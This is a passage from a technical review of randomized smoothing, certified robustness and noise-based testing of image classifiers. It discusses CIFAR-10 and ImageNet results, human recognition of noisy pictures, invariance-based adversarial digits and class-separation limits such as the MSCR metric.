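| 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 19.5 | 11.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 19.3 | 14.5 | 10.3 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 2.2 |

On ImageNet they were:

| σ | R = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
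| 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |

Sampling causes the sudden drops to zero. With 10,000 copies, the largest radius that can be certified is 3.2σ, or 0.80 at σ = 0.25 and 1.60 at σ = 0.5. Accuracy at σ = 0.25 is therefore 35.3% at a radius of 0.75 and zero at 1.0. At σ = 0.5, both datasets still have certified pictures at a radius of 1.5, but CIFAR-10 has none at 1.75 and ImageNet has none at 2.0. The limit for σ = 1.0 is 3.2, beyond the radii in either table. The zeros therefore don't mean that g becomes fragile at these distances. Using 100,000 copies would raise the limits to 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.91 at σ = 0.5.

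Below the limit, the results depend on how large a majority each noise level requires. To certify a radius R, the lower limit on the vote share must reach Φ(R/σ). For R = 0.75, that is 99.87% at σ = 0.25, 93.3% at σ = 0.5 and 77.3% at σ = 1.0. At σ = 0.25, no more than 3 of the 10,000 copies may receive another label. Raising σ to 0.5 relaxes the requirement enough to increase certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 35.3% to 38.2%. At σ = 1.0 the requirement is much lower, but so many pictures no longer have a majority for the correct label that certified accuracy falls to 25.2%.

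The results that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, which used 100,000 copies, follow the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at σ = 0.12 was 60% at a radius of 0.25 and zero at 0.5, and the sampling limit was 0.46. On ImageNet, accuracy at σ = 0.5 was 29% at a radius of 1.5 and zero at 2.0, and the limit was 1.91. The paper's summary table lists σ = 0.5 as the best choice for a radius of 2.0, with 19% accuracy, but this is probably a misprint because the detailed results give that 19% for σ = 1.0.

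Better base classifiers have since raised the accuracies, mostly at low noise. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at radius 0 rose from 77% in 2019 to 86.6% in the 2025 results for σ = 0.25, but only from 47% to 48.0% for σ = 1.0. At σ = 1.0 and a radius of 1.5, the 2019 classifier was more accurate, with 14% against 10.3%. Cohen and colleagues had trained a separate network on noisy pictures for each σ, so the comparison partly reflects differences in training. On ImageNet, accuracy rose at both noise levels, from 57% to 74.4% at σ = 0.5 and from 44% to 56.0% at σ = 1.0.

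The best noise level for a given radius also changed. In 2019, σ = 1.0 equalled σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0 and was better from 1.25 onwards. With the newer base classifier, σ = 0.5 remained slightly better up to a radius of 1.5. A σ copied from an older paper may therefore be too high for a better base classifier.

### Abstentions and errors

Certified accuracy counts both abstentions and wrong answers as failures. Súkeník and colleagues counted the two separately for classifiers they evaluated with Cohen's procedure. The classifiers' accuracies are within about two percentage points of the 2019 results for CIFAR-10.

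| σ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 81.4% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| 0.25 | 74.8% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| 0.5 | 65.2% | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| 1.0 | 47.2% | 29.0% | 23.8% |

Accuracy falls by 34 percentage points from the lowest noise level to the highest. Of those points, 25 come from more abstentions, where the procedure gives no answer for a picture, and 9 come from more errors.

Some of these abstentions result from setting p_B = 1 − p_A. If "cat" gets 45% of the votes, "dog" 30% and the other classes 25% combined, g returns "cat" by a clear margin, yet the procedure abstains because 45% is less than half. Using more copies would not help, but Súkeník and colleagues recommend estimating the runner-up's share separately, which would.

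A user who needs an answer but not a radius can use a weaker test that checks whether the winner is ahead of the runner-up. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that this test abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%, because g was wrong on most of the pictures where the test had abstained with 100 copies.

### Class regions that shrink

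Errors increase with σ partly because smoothing moves the decision boundary. In the strip example, once σ exceeds 1.48 times the half-width, g returns the surrounding class everywhere, even inside the strip. For a strip of half-width 0.1 at σ = 1.0, the surrounding class gets 92% of the votes at the centre, which gives a certified radius of 1.41 for an answer that differs from f's. If f was right, this certified answer is wrong. A certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, so computing certified accuracy also requires checking the answer against the true label.

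Cohen and colleagues used such a strip to show that R can also be far too small. Since g returns the surrounding class everywhere, no perturbation can change its output, yet the theorem certifies only a finite radius. They could make that radius as small as they liked by choosing the width of the strip.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, studied regions that are closed in every direction. For a ball of radius ρ, the length of the whole noise vector matters, and in high dimension most noisy copies leave the ball once σ√d exceeds ρ. On CIFAR-10, a ball of radius 10 disappears at a σ of only about 0.18, whereas a strip of half-width 10 would last until σ = 14.8. With c classes, they proved that the ball disappears by

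$$\sigma = \rho\,\sqrt{c/d}$$

at the latest, even if the class needs only a share of 1/c to survive. Regions that are open on one side, such as cones, do not disappear, but their tips recede in proportion to σ. A half-space does not shrink at all.

Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that a class confined to the volume spanned by the training pictures could not be certified at σ = 0.71 or above, whatever the dimension. Yet the 2019 classifiers labelled 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at σ = 1.0. Nearly all noisy copies at that level lie far beyond the cube of possible pictures, so the classifiers' class regions must extend that far too.

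Shrinking affects some classes much more than others. Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy pictures, with the same σ for training and smoothing, and calculated the accuracy for each class. They also averaged the certified radius in two ways, once over all test pictures, with errors counted as zero, and once over correctly labelled pictures only:

| σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Mean R, all pictures | Mean R, correct pictures |
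|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% | 93% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 89% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 82% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 21% | 73% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2.0 | 5% | 53% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.0 | 1% | 41% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The last column makes stronger noise look better at every step because its average excludes pictures that g gets wrong. Over all pictures, the mean radius peaks between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0. Noise reduced accuracy on cats in particular. In one of these experiments, g recognised 22% of cats at σ = 1.0, compared with 68% of ships.

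The imbalance was more extreme for networks trained without noise. At σ = 0.25, accuracy was zero for at least eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and 72% for the best one. Training on noisy images enlarges the regions of compact classes, which offsets part of the shrinkage, but it can enlarge them too much. At σ = 0.5, using ten noisy versions of each training image instead of one raised worst-class accuracy from 46% to 51%, but using fifty lowered it to 0%.

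## When noise erases what the input shows

A flip counts against a classifier only if the noisy copy still shows what the clean picture showed. For a large photograph at σ = 0.1 nobody would dispute that it does, but for a 32 by 32 picture at σ = 1.0 it is doubtful. The answer also depends on what it means for noise to preserve the class, which can be any of these:

- A person still recognises the class.
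- An ideal observer could still recover it. This is an imaginary viewer who knows exactly how the pictures and the noise arise and makes the best possible use of every pixel value.
- The dataset's label, which someone gave to the clean picture, is still the right label for the altered one.

Noise may hide a frog from people while the pixel values still contain enough evidence for a computer to identify it. A faint but carefully chosen change may turn a horse into something that people no longer call a horse, making the label wrong even though nothing obscures the picture. Random noise leaves the label "frog" correct, because the camera did photograph a frog, even when the noise is so strong that the only sensible answer is "I can't tell".

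A tester can fairly count a flip as the classifier's error if people still recognise the object. If an ideal observer would often be wrong, no classifier could do much better. When people can't recognise the object but an ideal observer usually would, a better classifier is possible in principle, though the one under test may already do better than a person.

### The best possible viewer

Suppose a picture is either a or b, with equal probability, and the two are a distance D apart. An observer who knows both pictures and the noise level receives a noisy copy z of one of them. The probability density of Gaussian noise falls with its length, so the more likely original is whichever picture is closer to z. If the original was a, then z = a + ε, and the squared distances differ by

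$$\|z-b\|^2 - \|z-a\|^2 = D^2 - 2D\,(u\cdot\varepsilon),$$

where u is the unit vector pointing from a to b. The observer is wrong when this difference is negative, which happens when the noise moves the picture more than D/2 toward b. The movement u·ε is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so

$$\text{error} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right).$$

This is also the flip rate for a flat boundary halfway between the two pictures. No classifier can have a lower average error on the pair. For D = 5, the formula gives:

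| Noise level σ | Noise length on CIFAR-10 | Error of the ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13.9 | practically zero |
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 3 in 10 million |
| 1.0 | 55.4 | 0.6% |
| 1.5 | 83 | 4.8% |
| 2.0 | 111 | 11% |
| 5.0 | 277 | 31% |

At σ = 0.5, the noise is more than five times as long as the distance between the pictures, yet the observer is almost never wrong. The noise typically moves the copy only 0.5 along the line from a to b, and an error requires a move of 2.5 toward the other picture. The rest of the noise lies in the other 3,071 directions, which contain no evidence about which picture was the original.

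A noisy copy of a is typically 27.7 from a and 28.2 from b. Variation in the length of the noise hardly affects this comparison, because a longer noise vector puts the copy farther from both pictures. This is true even though the length varies by about 0.35 from copy to copy, almost as much as the gap between the two distances.

The formula also shows why picture size matters. If each pixel becomes a 4 by 4 block of identical pixels, D becomes four times as long, and the observer can tolerate four times the noise level. This is probably why Cohen and colleagues' noisy hummingbird is easier to recognise in the larger picture, where a viewer can average the noise over neighbouring pixels.

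The two-picture error is an optimistic standard for real classifiers. A classifier has to recognise frogs it has never seen, so it cannot compare the input with one known frog. The ideal observer would add up the probability of every possible frog and every possible truck, which nobody can calculate for photographs. More classes mean more ways to be wrong, and cutting off noisy values below 0 or above 1 discards evidence. So although a high value of Φ(−D/(2σ)) proves that no classifier could reliably tell those two pictures apart, a low value doesn't prove that a classifier could have recognised the object.

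This limit applies to a single noisy copy, whereas randomized smoothing only needs the base classifier to be right on a majority of copies. At σ = 5.0 the ideal observer is right on 69% of copies, so with it as the base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g would still return the right answer for both pictures. Because the observer's boundary is flat, the certified radius would be 2.5 at every noise level if the vote shares were known exactly. So noise that is too strong for a fair test of single answers can still be usable for certification.

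### People and networks in noise

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared how well people and image networks recognise pictures under twelve kinds of distortion, including noise. In each trial, a picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask for another 200 milliseconds. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. The short exposure and the mask were meant to limit feedback in the brain, because the networks process a picture in a single pass. Five people took part in the noise experiment, and each completed 1,280 trials, 160 at each of eight noise levels.

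The noise was uniform, not Gaussian. The researchers converted each picture to greyscale, reduced its contrast to 30% and added a random number between −w and w to each pixel. The low contrast kept all values between 0 and 1 until w exceeded 0.35. At w = 0.6 they had to clip 17% of the pixels to that range, and at w = 0.9 they had to clip 44%.

A width of w corresponds to a σ of about 1.9w, because uniform noise has a standard deviation of w/√3 and restoring the picture to full contrast would magnify the noise by a factor of 1/0.3. This conversion is only a rough guide, partly because the eye can average out some of the independent noise across three colour channels, which it cannot do in a grey picture.

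An earlier version of the study, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), gives accuracies for this experiment. Without noise, people named 80.5% of the pictures correctly. They still managed 75.1% at w = 0.1, but only 45.6% at w = 0.35 and 16.8% at w = 0.6, where guessing would give 6.25%. The networks began at a similar level and fell much faster. Between w = 0 and w = 0.1, VGG-16 dropped from 89.9% to 44.0%, GoogLeNet from 81.7% to 34.0% and AlexNet from 70.0% to 19.3%. The widths at which people and networks had about the same accuracy were as follows, with the comparable σ in brackets:

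| Accuracy | People | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 46% | 0.35 (0.67) | 0.10 (0.19) | 0.08 (0.15) | 0.06 (0.12) |
| about 17% | 0.60 (1.15) | 0.19 (0.37) | 0.15 (0.29) | 0.10 (0.19) |

By the human standard, flips in large photographs at a σ of about 0.2 counted as network errors, but at a σ of about 1.15 people could hardly recognise anything either. People would probably have scored higher with longer viewing. Geirhos and colleagues also suspect that mixing the noise levels at random made the task harder for people than separate blocks would have. Human recognition therefore doesn't set a single noise threshold, and a tester who uses it as the standard has to state the viewing time.

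People's wrong answers were spread over many categories, but at w = 0.35 AlexNet labeled 92% of pictures "bottle", GoogLeNet labeled 86% "bottle", and VGG-16 labeled 63% "dog". A network that labels almost everything "bottle" will have few flips on a picture of a bottle, even if it no longer responds to anything in the picture. So a low flip rate in strong noise is evidence of recognition only if the network's answers still differ between pictures.

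A machine can recover more from a distorted picture than people do. In the 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on distorted pictures. Each network was far better than people at the kind of distortion it had trained on, so the pictures contained usable evidence that people had missed in 200 milliseconds of viewing. But networks trained on uniform noise were close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and vice versa. Even networks trained on every distortion except one of these noise types were right on only 11% to 14% of pictures with the missing type, whereas a network trained on that type exceeded 70%.

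Newer models have closed much of the gap with people on distorted images. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unusual distortions, reports that the best current models match or slightly exceed the best human observers. People were still better than most models on mosaic and glitched pictures, but the models were typically more accurate when objects were partly covered or their brightness was altered. These distortions are not plain pixel noise, so the results don't give a new figure for the σ at which people and machines fail, but they make it risky to assume that a person will recognise more than the classifier does. If a current model changes its answer on a picture that people can't recognise, the tester can't use human judgement to decide whether the new answer is wrong.

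### Small changes that alter the true class

A classifier can also fail by keeping the same answer when a change to a picture alters its true class. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied this failure in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* and called the altered pictures invariance-based adversarial examples. In one case, altering 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but robust networks still answer "3".

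Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the experiments, which use the MNIST digits. Their automated attack works without access to any classifier:

1. It takes a test digit and collects training digits with a different label.
2. It rotates, shifts, slants and resizes the training digits slightly, which should not alter their class, and looks for a close match to the test digit.
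3. It moves the test digit's pixels toward the match, none of them by more than a fixed L∞ limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of those who saw the digit agreed on a label different from the original. Attacks succeeded on 21 of 100 digits with a limit of 0.3, and on 37 with a limit of 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and at a limit of 0.4 these succeeded 88% of the time.

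One network had a mathematical proof of robustness, obtained by a method other than randomized smoothing. For 87% of test digits, the proof guarantees that the network gives the dataset's label under every change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people's labels on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with the people's labels on 12%. The proof was correct, but the region it covered included changes that altered the right answer.

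In the 2019 experiments, an undefended network also failed on every digit that the L∞ attack had successfully altered, so that comparison did not show whether robust training was responsible for these errors. In the 2020 version, the undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the successful examples at a limit of 0.3, against 0% for a network adversarially trained at that limit. However, there were only 21 such examples, so the difference was seven digits. Better evidence comes from a series of networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained at increasing limits. The larger the limit, the less often the network agreed with people on the altered digits, and the harm was already visible at training limits below 0.1.

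The success rate of another attack, which changes about 25 pixels by any amount, is also uncertain. The 2019 paper reports 48 of 100 digits in the text and 55% in a table. The 2020 paper reports 55, but its counts of changed, unchanged and disputed digits add up to 107. Roughly half of the digits changed class by either count.

An L∞ limit of 0.4 is very large. It allows white strokes to fall to 0.6 and the black background to rise to 0.4, which leaves a fifth of the original contrast, so a person with an image editor can draw a different digit within the limit. A network can be insensitive to such changes and still score well on the test set. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how clean the dataset is. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the ambiguous or shifted digits that would expose the error are missing. When they added rotated and shifted digits to the training data,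 the networks agreed with people more often, though still less often than an undefended network.

### The argument against large regions of stability

For a picture x, let r*(x) be the length of the shortest perturbation that gives x a different true class. If a classifier labels x correctly and gives the same label to every picture within a radius R larger than r*(x), it must mislabel at least one of those pictures. This follows from the definitions, so the only open question is whether R exceeds r*(x).

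Choosing a smaller R removes the forced error, but the L2 length of a change is still a poor measure of how much it alters what a picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, using a perturbation of length 19. A random perturbation of the same length was, in their judgement, imperceptible. Similarly, Jacobsen and colleagues removed a tennis ball from a picture with a change of length 23.2, while another change of length 24.3 was nearly invisible. A radius small enough to exclude the pineapple therefore also excludes many harmless changes, and the classifier may fail on those. Tramèr and colleagues proved that there is no simple repair, because a distance measure that always put pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes would already solve the classification task.

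The argument assumes that the classifier must be stable at every point of the region, but a noise test checks only typical noisy copies. On a 224 by 224 picture, random noise of length 19 has a σ of about 0.05. To get halfway from the goldfinch to the pineapple, a noisy copy would have to move 9.5 in that one direction, or nearly 200σ. A classifier can therefore pass the noise test by labelling every noisy copy anyone will ever draw "goldfinch", and still label the pineapple correctly.

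Noise makes errors unavoidable only when σ is large enough that even the ideal observer makes them. A classifier can be right on 99% of the noisy copies of both a and b only if Φ(−D/(2σ)) is at most 1%, which means that σ can't exceed 0.21D. For D = 5 the limit is about 1.07, and for D = 19 it is about 4.1, far above the levels in common use.

Experiments on people show the same gap between random and chosen changes. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, estimated that people's recognition of ImageNet pictures is stable under random perturbations of length up to 30, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.08. They then used an adversarially trained network to choose perturbations of that length. In a task with nine animal categories, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbation was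 chosen to make people see a particular category, they picked that category 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. Perturbations chosen with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people.

So testing whether people can recognize images in random noise can't show that every change of the same length leaves an image's content intact. The contrast is similar in L∞. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a patterned change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and other work in which deliberately chosen changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. The random changes of up to 27/255 that Siedel and colleagues use add only a light grain.

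The argument does apply to randomized smoothing, because a certificate is a worst-case guarantee. The length to compare with r*(x) is the certified radius, not the noise length. If g labels both a and b correctly, their certified regions can't overlap, so their radii add up to at most D. Cohen and colleagues tabulate ImageNet radii of up to 3.0, far below the lengths of 19 to 23 for the changes in the examples above. Those changes are probably not the shortest possible, though, and Tramèr and colleagues expect shorter ones wherever the object in the picture is small.

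The margin is narrower on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their most robust network with changes of up to 8/255 per coordinate and showed people the pictures that fooled it. They estimated that the original label no longer fit about 10% of attacked pictures. The human study was small, but their separate forecast of how accuracy grows with more data and computation also levelled off near 90%. A change of 8/255 on all 3,072 coordinates has an L2 length of 1.74, so a certified radius of 2.0 includes every change this attack can make. In the 2025 results, only 4.9% of pictures were certified at that radius, and they are probably not the ones whose class is easiest to alter. If better classifiers raise that share substantially, some of the gain could come from certifying the original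 label for altered pictures that no longer show that class, and certified accuracy would count this as success.

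## Distances between classes as a limit on test noise

A tester who can't ask people whether a frog is still recognisable could try to read the strongest acceptable noise off the dataset. If the closest frog and truck are a known distance apart, changes shorter than half that distance leave each picture closer to its own original than to the other one. The distance between the two closest examples with different labels is the class separation of the dataset. Half of it is

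$$\varepsilon_{\min} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\min_{y_i \neq y_j} \|x_i - x_j\|,$$

where y_i is the label of example x_i.

### The argument from class separation

Networks that train to withstand attacks usually lose accuracy on unaltered pictures, and several researchers had concluded that this loss is inevitable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that it isn't:

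1. In standard image datasets, examples with different labels are at least 2ε_min apart, and ε_min is well above zero.
2. Take a classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest class. An input less than ε_min from some frog is more than ε_min from every example of every other class, by the triangle inequality, so the classifier answers "frog".
3. This classifier is right on every example and keeps its answer under every perturbation shorter than ε_min.
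4. The perturbations in standard robustness experiments are shorter than ε_min.
5. The data therefore leave room for a classifier that is both accurate and robust, and the observed loss of accuracy comes from the training methods.

Steps 2 and 3 are a proof, valid for any norm and any number of classes. Steps 1 and 4 rest on measurements in the L∞ norm:

| Dataset | Usual attack size | Closest pair, both in training set | Closest pair, test and training | ε_min ÷ attack size |
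|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

Yang and colleagues describe the full separation as three to seven times the attack size. The proof uses the ratio in the last column, which is based on half the separation. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) repeats "3 to 7" as the ratio for half the separation, which is twice the correct value.

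The argument's weakest point is that the table gives distances between pictures in a dataset, while the proof depends on distances between all pictures that could belong to each class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that closer pairs exist but are too rare to appear in a test set. For MNIST, ε_min is 0.37, yet Tramèr and colleagues changed the true class of 21 out of 100 digits without changing any pixel's value by more than 0.3. A classifier that gave the same answer everywhere within 0.37 of each test digit would be wrong on those altered digits.

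The existence of a good classifier also doesn't mean that training will find it. Yang and colleagues trained networks on the test pictures themselves, and these reached 99.99% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. This shows that a network can represent such a classifier, but no one can train on future inputs. When they used only the training pictures, their most robust CIFAR-10 network was right on 91% of those pictures under attack, but on only 48.6% of attacked test pictures and 84.5% of clean ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised accuracy on attacked test pictures from 48.6% to 52.3%. They conclude that robust training generalises badly, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to poor generalisation. For classes that a plane can separate with a margin, *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust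 Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves that the number of examples needed for a robust classifier grows in proportion to the dimension, while the number needed for an accurate one does not.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, object that the separation between classes doesn't show how close a new picture is to its own class. They gave each test picture the label of its nearest training picture in L∞ distance. This rule was wrong on 82% of CIFAR-10 and 21% of MNIST pictures. (Their table labels these figures "accuracy", but their text treats them as error rates, which is far more plausible.) They infer that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict in pixel space, but the failure of one simple classifier doesn't rule out a better one.

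Their result does show that L∞ distance has little to do with class, and a check by Yang and colleagues supports this. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from a training picture to the nearest one with a different label is 0.479, and it was 0.476 after they shuffled the labels at random. So pictures of frogs are not appreciably closer to other frog pictures than to pictures of trucks. The classes are separated mainly because all the pictures are far from one another.

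### A noise test at half the separation

Siedel and colleagues turned ε_min into a standard noise level for testing. Their metric, minimal separation corruption robustness (MSCR), takes four steps:

1. Find the closest pair of examples with different labels and halve the distance to get ε_min.
2. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the clean test set.
3. Add random noise, uniformly distributed within ε_min of each test example, and measure the accuracy again. In L∞, every coordinate gets an independent random number between −ε_min and ε_min.
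4. Calculate

$$\text{MSCR} = \frac{\text{noisy accuracy} - \text{clean accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

With this noise, a copy of a frog image and a copy of a truck image from the dataset can never be identical. Some classifier could therefore label all the copies correctly, and Siedel and colleagues interpret a negative MSCR as the share of accuracy that a classifier could have avoided losing.

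On CIFAR-10, ε_min is 0.106, or 27/255. They trained networks with different amounts of uniform noise, repeated each training 20 times and tested with one noisy copy per picture. The columns below give the largest change per coordinate in training, the rows the largest change in the test, and the entries the mean accuracy in per cent:

| Test noise | No training noise | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.106 | 0.15 |
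|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 | 90.4 | 88.6 | 86.1 | 82.0 |
| 0.03 | 89.2 | 90.7 | 89.0 | 86.3 | 82.2 |
| 0.05 | 84.1 | 90.8 | 89.5 | 86.7 | 82.5 |
| 0.07 | 76.7 | 90.1 | 89.9 | 87.3 | 83.1 |
| 0.106 (ε_min) | 59.3 | 83.8 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 84.2 |
| 0.15 | 37.5 | 65.3 | 77.3 | 86.1 | 85.4 |
| **MSCR** | −35.4% | −7.3% | −0.4% | +2.5% | +2.7% |

The normally trained network loses 32.4 percentage points of accuracy at ε_min, which is 35.4% of its clean accuracy. The network trained at 0.07 loses almost none, but its clean accuracy is three points lower than the normally trained network's.

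A less accurate classifier can have a higher MSCR. The network trained at 0.15 has the highest score because its clean accuracy is low, yet it labels fewer noisy pictures correctly at ε_min than the network trained at 0.07 (84.2% against 88.3%). Siedel and colleagues explain positive scores by noting that misclassified pictures tend to lie near the boundary, so noise often pushes them into the correct class. The table suggests another cause, because each noise-trained network is most accurate when the test noise is close to its training noise, so clean pictures are probably unlike those it was trained on. Anyone reporting MSCR should therefore also report clean and noisy accuracy.

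### Why nothing special happens at ε_min

Siedel and colleagues tested whether robust networks keep their accuracy up to ε_min and lose it quickly beyond, as they should if ε_min marked a real limit. They found no such change and conclude that other test levels measure robustness equally well. They also found that ε_min does not predict the best training noise. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was highest with training noise of 0.01 to 0.02, less than a fifth of ε_min, although the gain over ordinary training was not statistically significant. On an artificial dataset of 4,674 points in a plane, the best training noise was 0.007, nearly twice the ε_min of 0.004. They recommend testing with the corruptions a classifier will meet in use when the tester knows what these are. They claim that testing at ε_min requires no such knowledge and gives a score with a clear meaning.

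The absence of a threshold follows from the geometry. Above ε_min, the boxes of possible noisy copies around the two closest pictures start to overlap, but a random copy almost never lands in the overlap. To do so, it has to fall within the shared range on every coordinate at once. For pictures a and b and uniform noise up to ε, the share of copies that do is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{d}\left(1-\frac{|a_i-b_i|}{2\varepsilon}\right) \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\sum_i |a_i-b_i|}{2\varepsilon}\right).$$

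Any two CIFAR-10 training pictures with different labels are at least 2.75 apart in L2. If the largest difference between two such pictures on any coordinate is 0.212, their absolute differences must add up to at least 2.75²/0.212, or about 36. At ε = 0.15, well above ε_min, fewer than one noisy copy in 10⁵¹ falls in the overlap, so practically all errors at 0.15 are as avoidable for this pair as those at 0.106. Half the separation limits what a classifier can withstand when an adversary chooses the perturbation, but it is far too cautious a limit for random noise in thousands of dimensions.

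### One pair of pictures sets the limit

The CIFAR-10 training set contains about 1.1 billion pairs of pictures with different labels, but ε_min depends only on the closest pair, so a single labelling mistake can change the test. In SVHN, one picture appears twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5. This makes the separation zero, so the MSCR test would add no noise and every classifier would get a perfect score of zero. Yang and colleagues report a separation of 0.094 after removing three of the 73,257 training pictures, one of them clearly mislabelled. In Restricted ImageNet, they removed three pictures that each appeared as both a cat and a dog, along with two very noisy ones. Testers who clean the same data differently can end up with different noise levels. For example, Park and colleagues report a separation of 0.235 for the Restricted ImageNet training set, while Yang and colleagues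 report 0.180.

Adding examples can lower the minimum but never raise it. If the classes can come arbitrarily close, ε_min goes to zero as the dataset grows, even though the task and the classifier stay the same.

An unusual pair of classes has a similar effect. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size as CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 classes. Park and colleagues measured a separation of 0.067 for CIFAR-100 and 0.211 for CIFAR-10, so an MSCR test would use less than a third as much noise on CIFAR-100. Yet the distance between the closest pictures of two classes, averaged over pairs of classes, is larger in CIFAR-100 (0.371 against 0.309).

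Averaging over examples gives a more stable number, but on CIFAR-10 the average carries almost no information about the classes, since shuffling the labels hardly changed it. Shuffling lowered the minimum from 0.212 to 0.125. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes a measure between these two, the optimal transport distance. It is the least total movement that would turn the examples of one class into those of another, so it depends on all the examples. Nobody appears to have derived a test noise level from it.

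### Why equal length does not give an equivalent σ

A tester who prefers Gaussian noise might choose the σ that gives the same noise length as uniform noise at ε_min. For CIFAR-10 this gives σ = ε_min/√3 = 0.061 and a length of about 3.4.

For a flat boundary that depends on many pixels, the two kinds of noise have nearly the same flip rate, because the movement towards the boundary is a sum of many small independent terms and so is close to Gaussian for both. The flip rates differ when the boundary depends on only a few pixels. For example, if a label changes once a single pixel value rises by 0.12, uniform noise up to 0.106 never changes the label, while Gaussian noise at σ = 0.061 changes it in 2.5% of draws.

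Gaussian noise also loses the property that motivated ε_min. At σ = 0.061, about 8% of the coordinates move by more than 0.106, which is about 250 coordinates in each CIFAR-10 picture, and the largest movement is typically about 0.23. Practically no Gaussian copy stays inside the box. Keeping 95% of copies inside requires a σ of about 0.025. The choice between these two conversions greatly affects the test. With a flat boundary at a distance of 0.15, flips occur in 0.7% of draws at σ = 0.061, but in only one draw in a billion at σ = 0.025.

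In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) used simulation to check how much different kinds of noise overlap. They drew 1,000 random perturbations from an L2 ball of radius 4 with the dimension of CIFAR-10, and 1,000 from L∞ boxes of various sizes. Over a range of box sizes, most perturbations from either shape lay outside the other. The same arithmetic as above puts that range at about 0.125 to 0.27. Below 0.125, most noise from the box fits inside the ball, and above 0.27, most noise from the ball fits inside the box.

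Measuring the separation in L2 from the start doesn't solve the problem. Half the L2 separation of CIFAR-10 is 1.38, and Gaussian noise of that length has σ = 0.025. But this noise moves a picture only about 0.025 towards any particular other picture. Even at σ = 0.59, an ideal observer could tell the closest two pictures from different classes apart 99% of the time. The uniform noise in the MSCR test has a length of 3.4, more than the whole L2 separation of 2.75, but it is harmless because it also moves a picture very little towards any particular other picture.

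All of these equivalents except 0.59 are also too small to find boundaries at the distances that matter in most L2 attacks. Noise with σ = 0.061 would practically never cross a flat boundary 0.5 away, so an MSCR close to zero does not rule out an adversarial example at that distance.

### A stricter limit from mixtures of pictures

The closest picture of another class may not be the closest point that belongs to it. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, therefore considered mixtures of pictures as well. For each training picture x, they proceeded as follows:

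1. For every other class, they found the d pictures closest to x in L2, where d is the number of coordinates.
2. They formed all weighted averages of those pictures, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. This set is the convex hull of the pictures.
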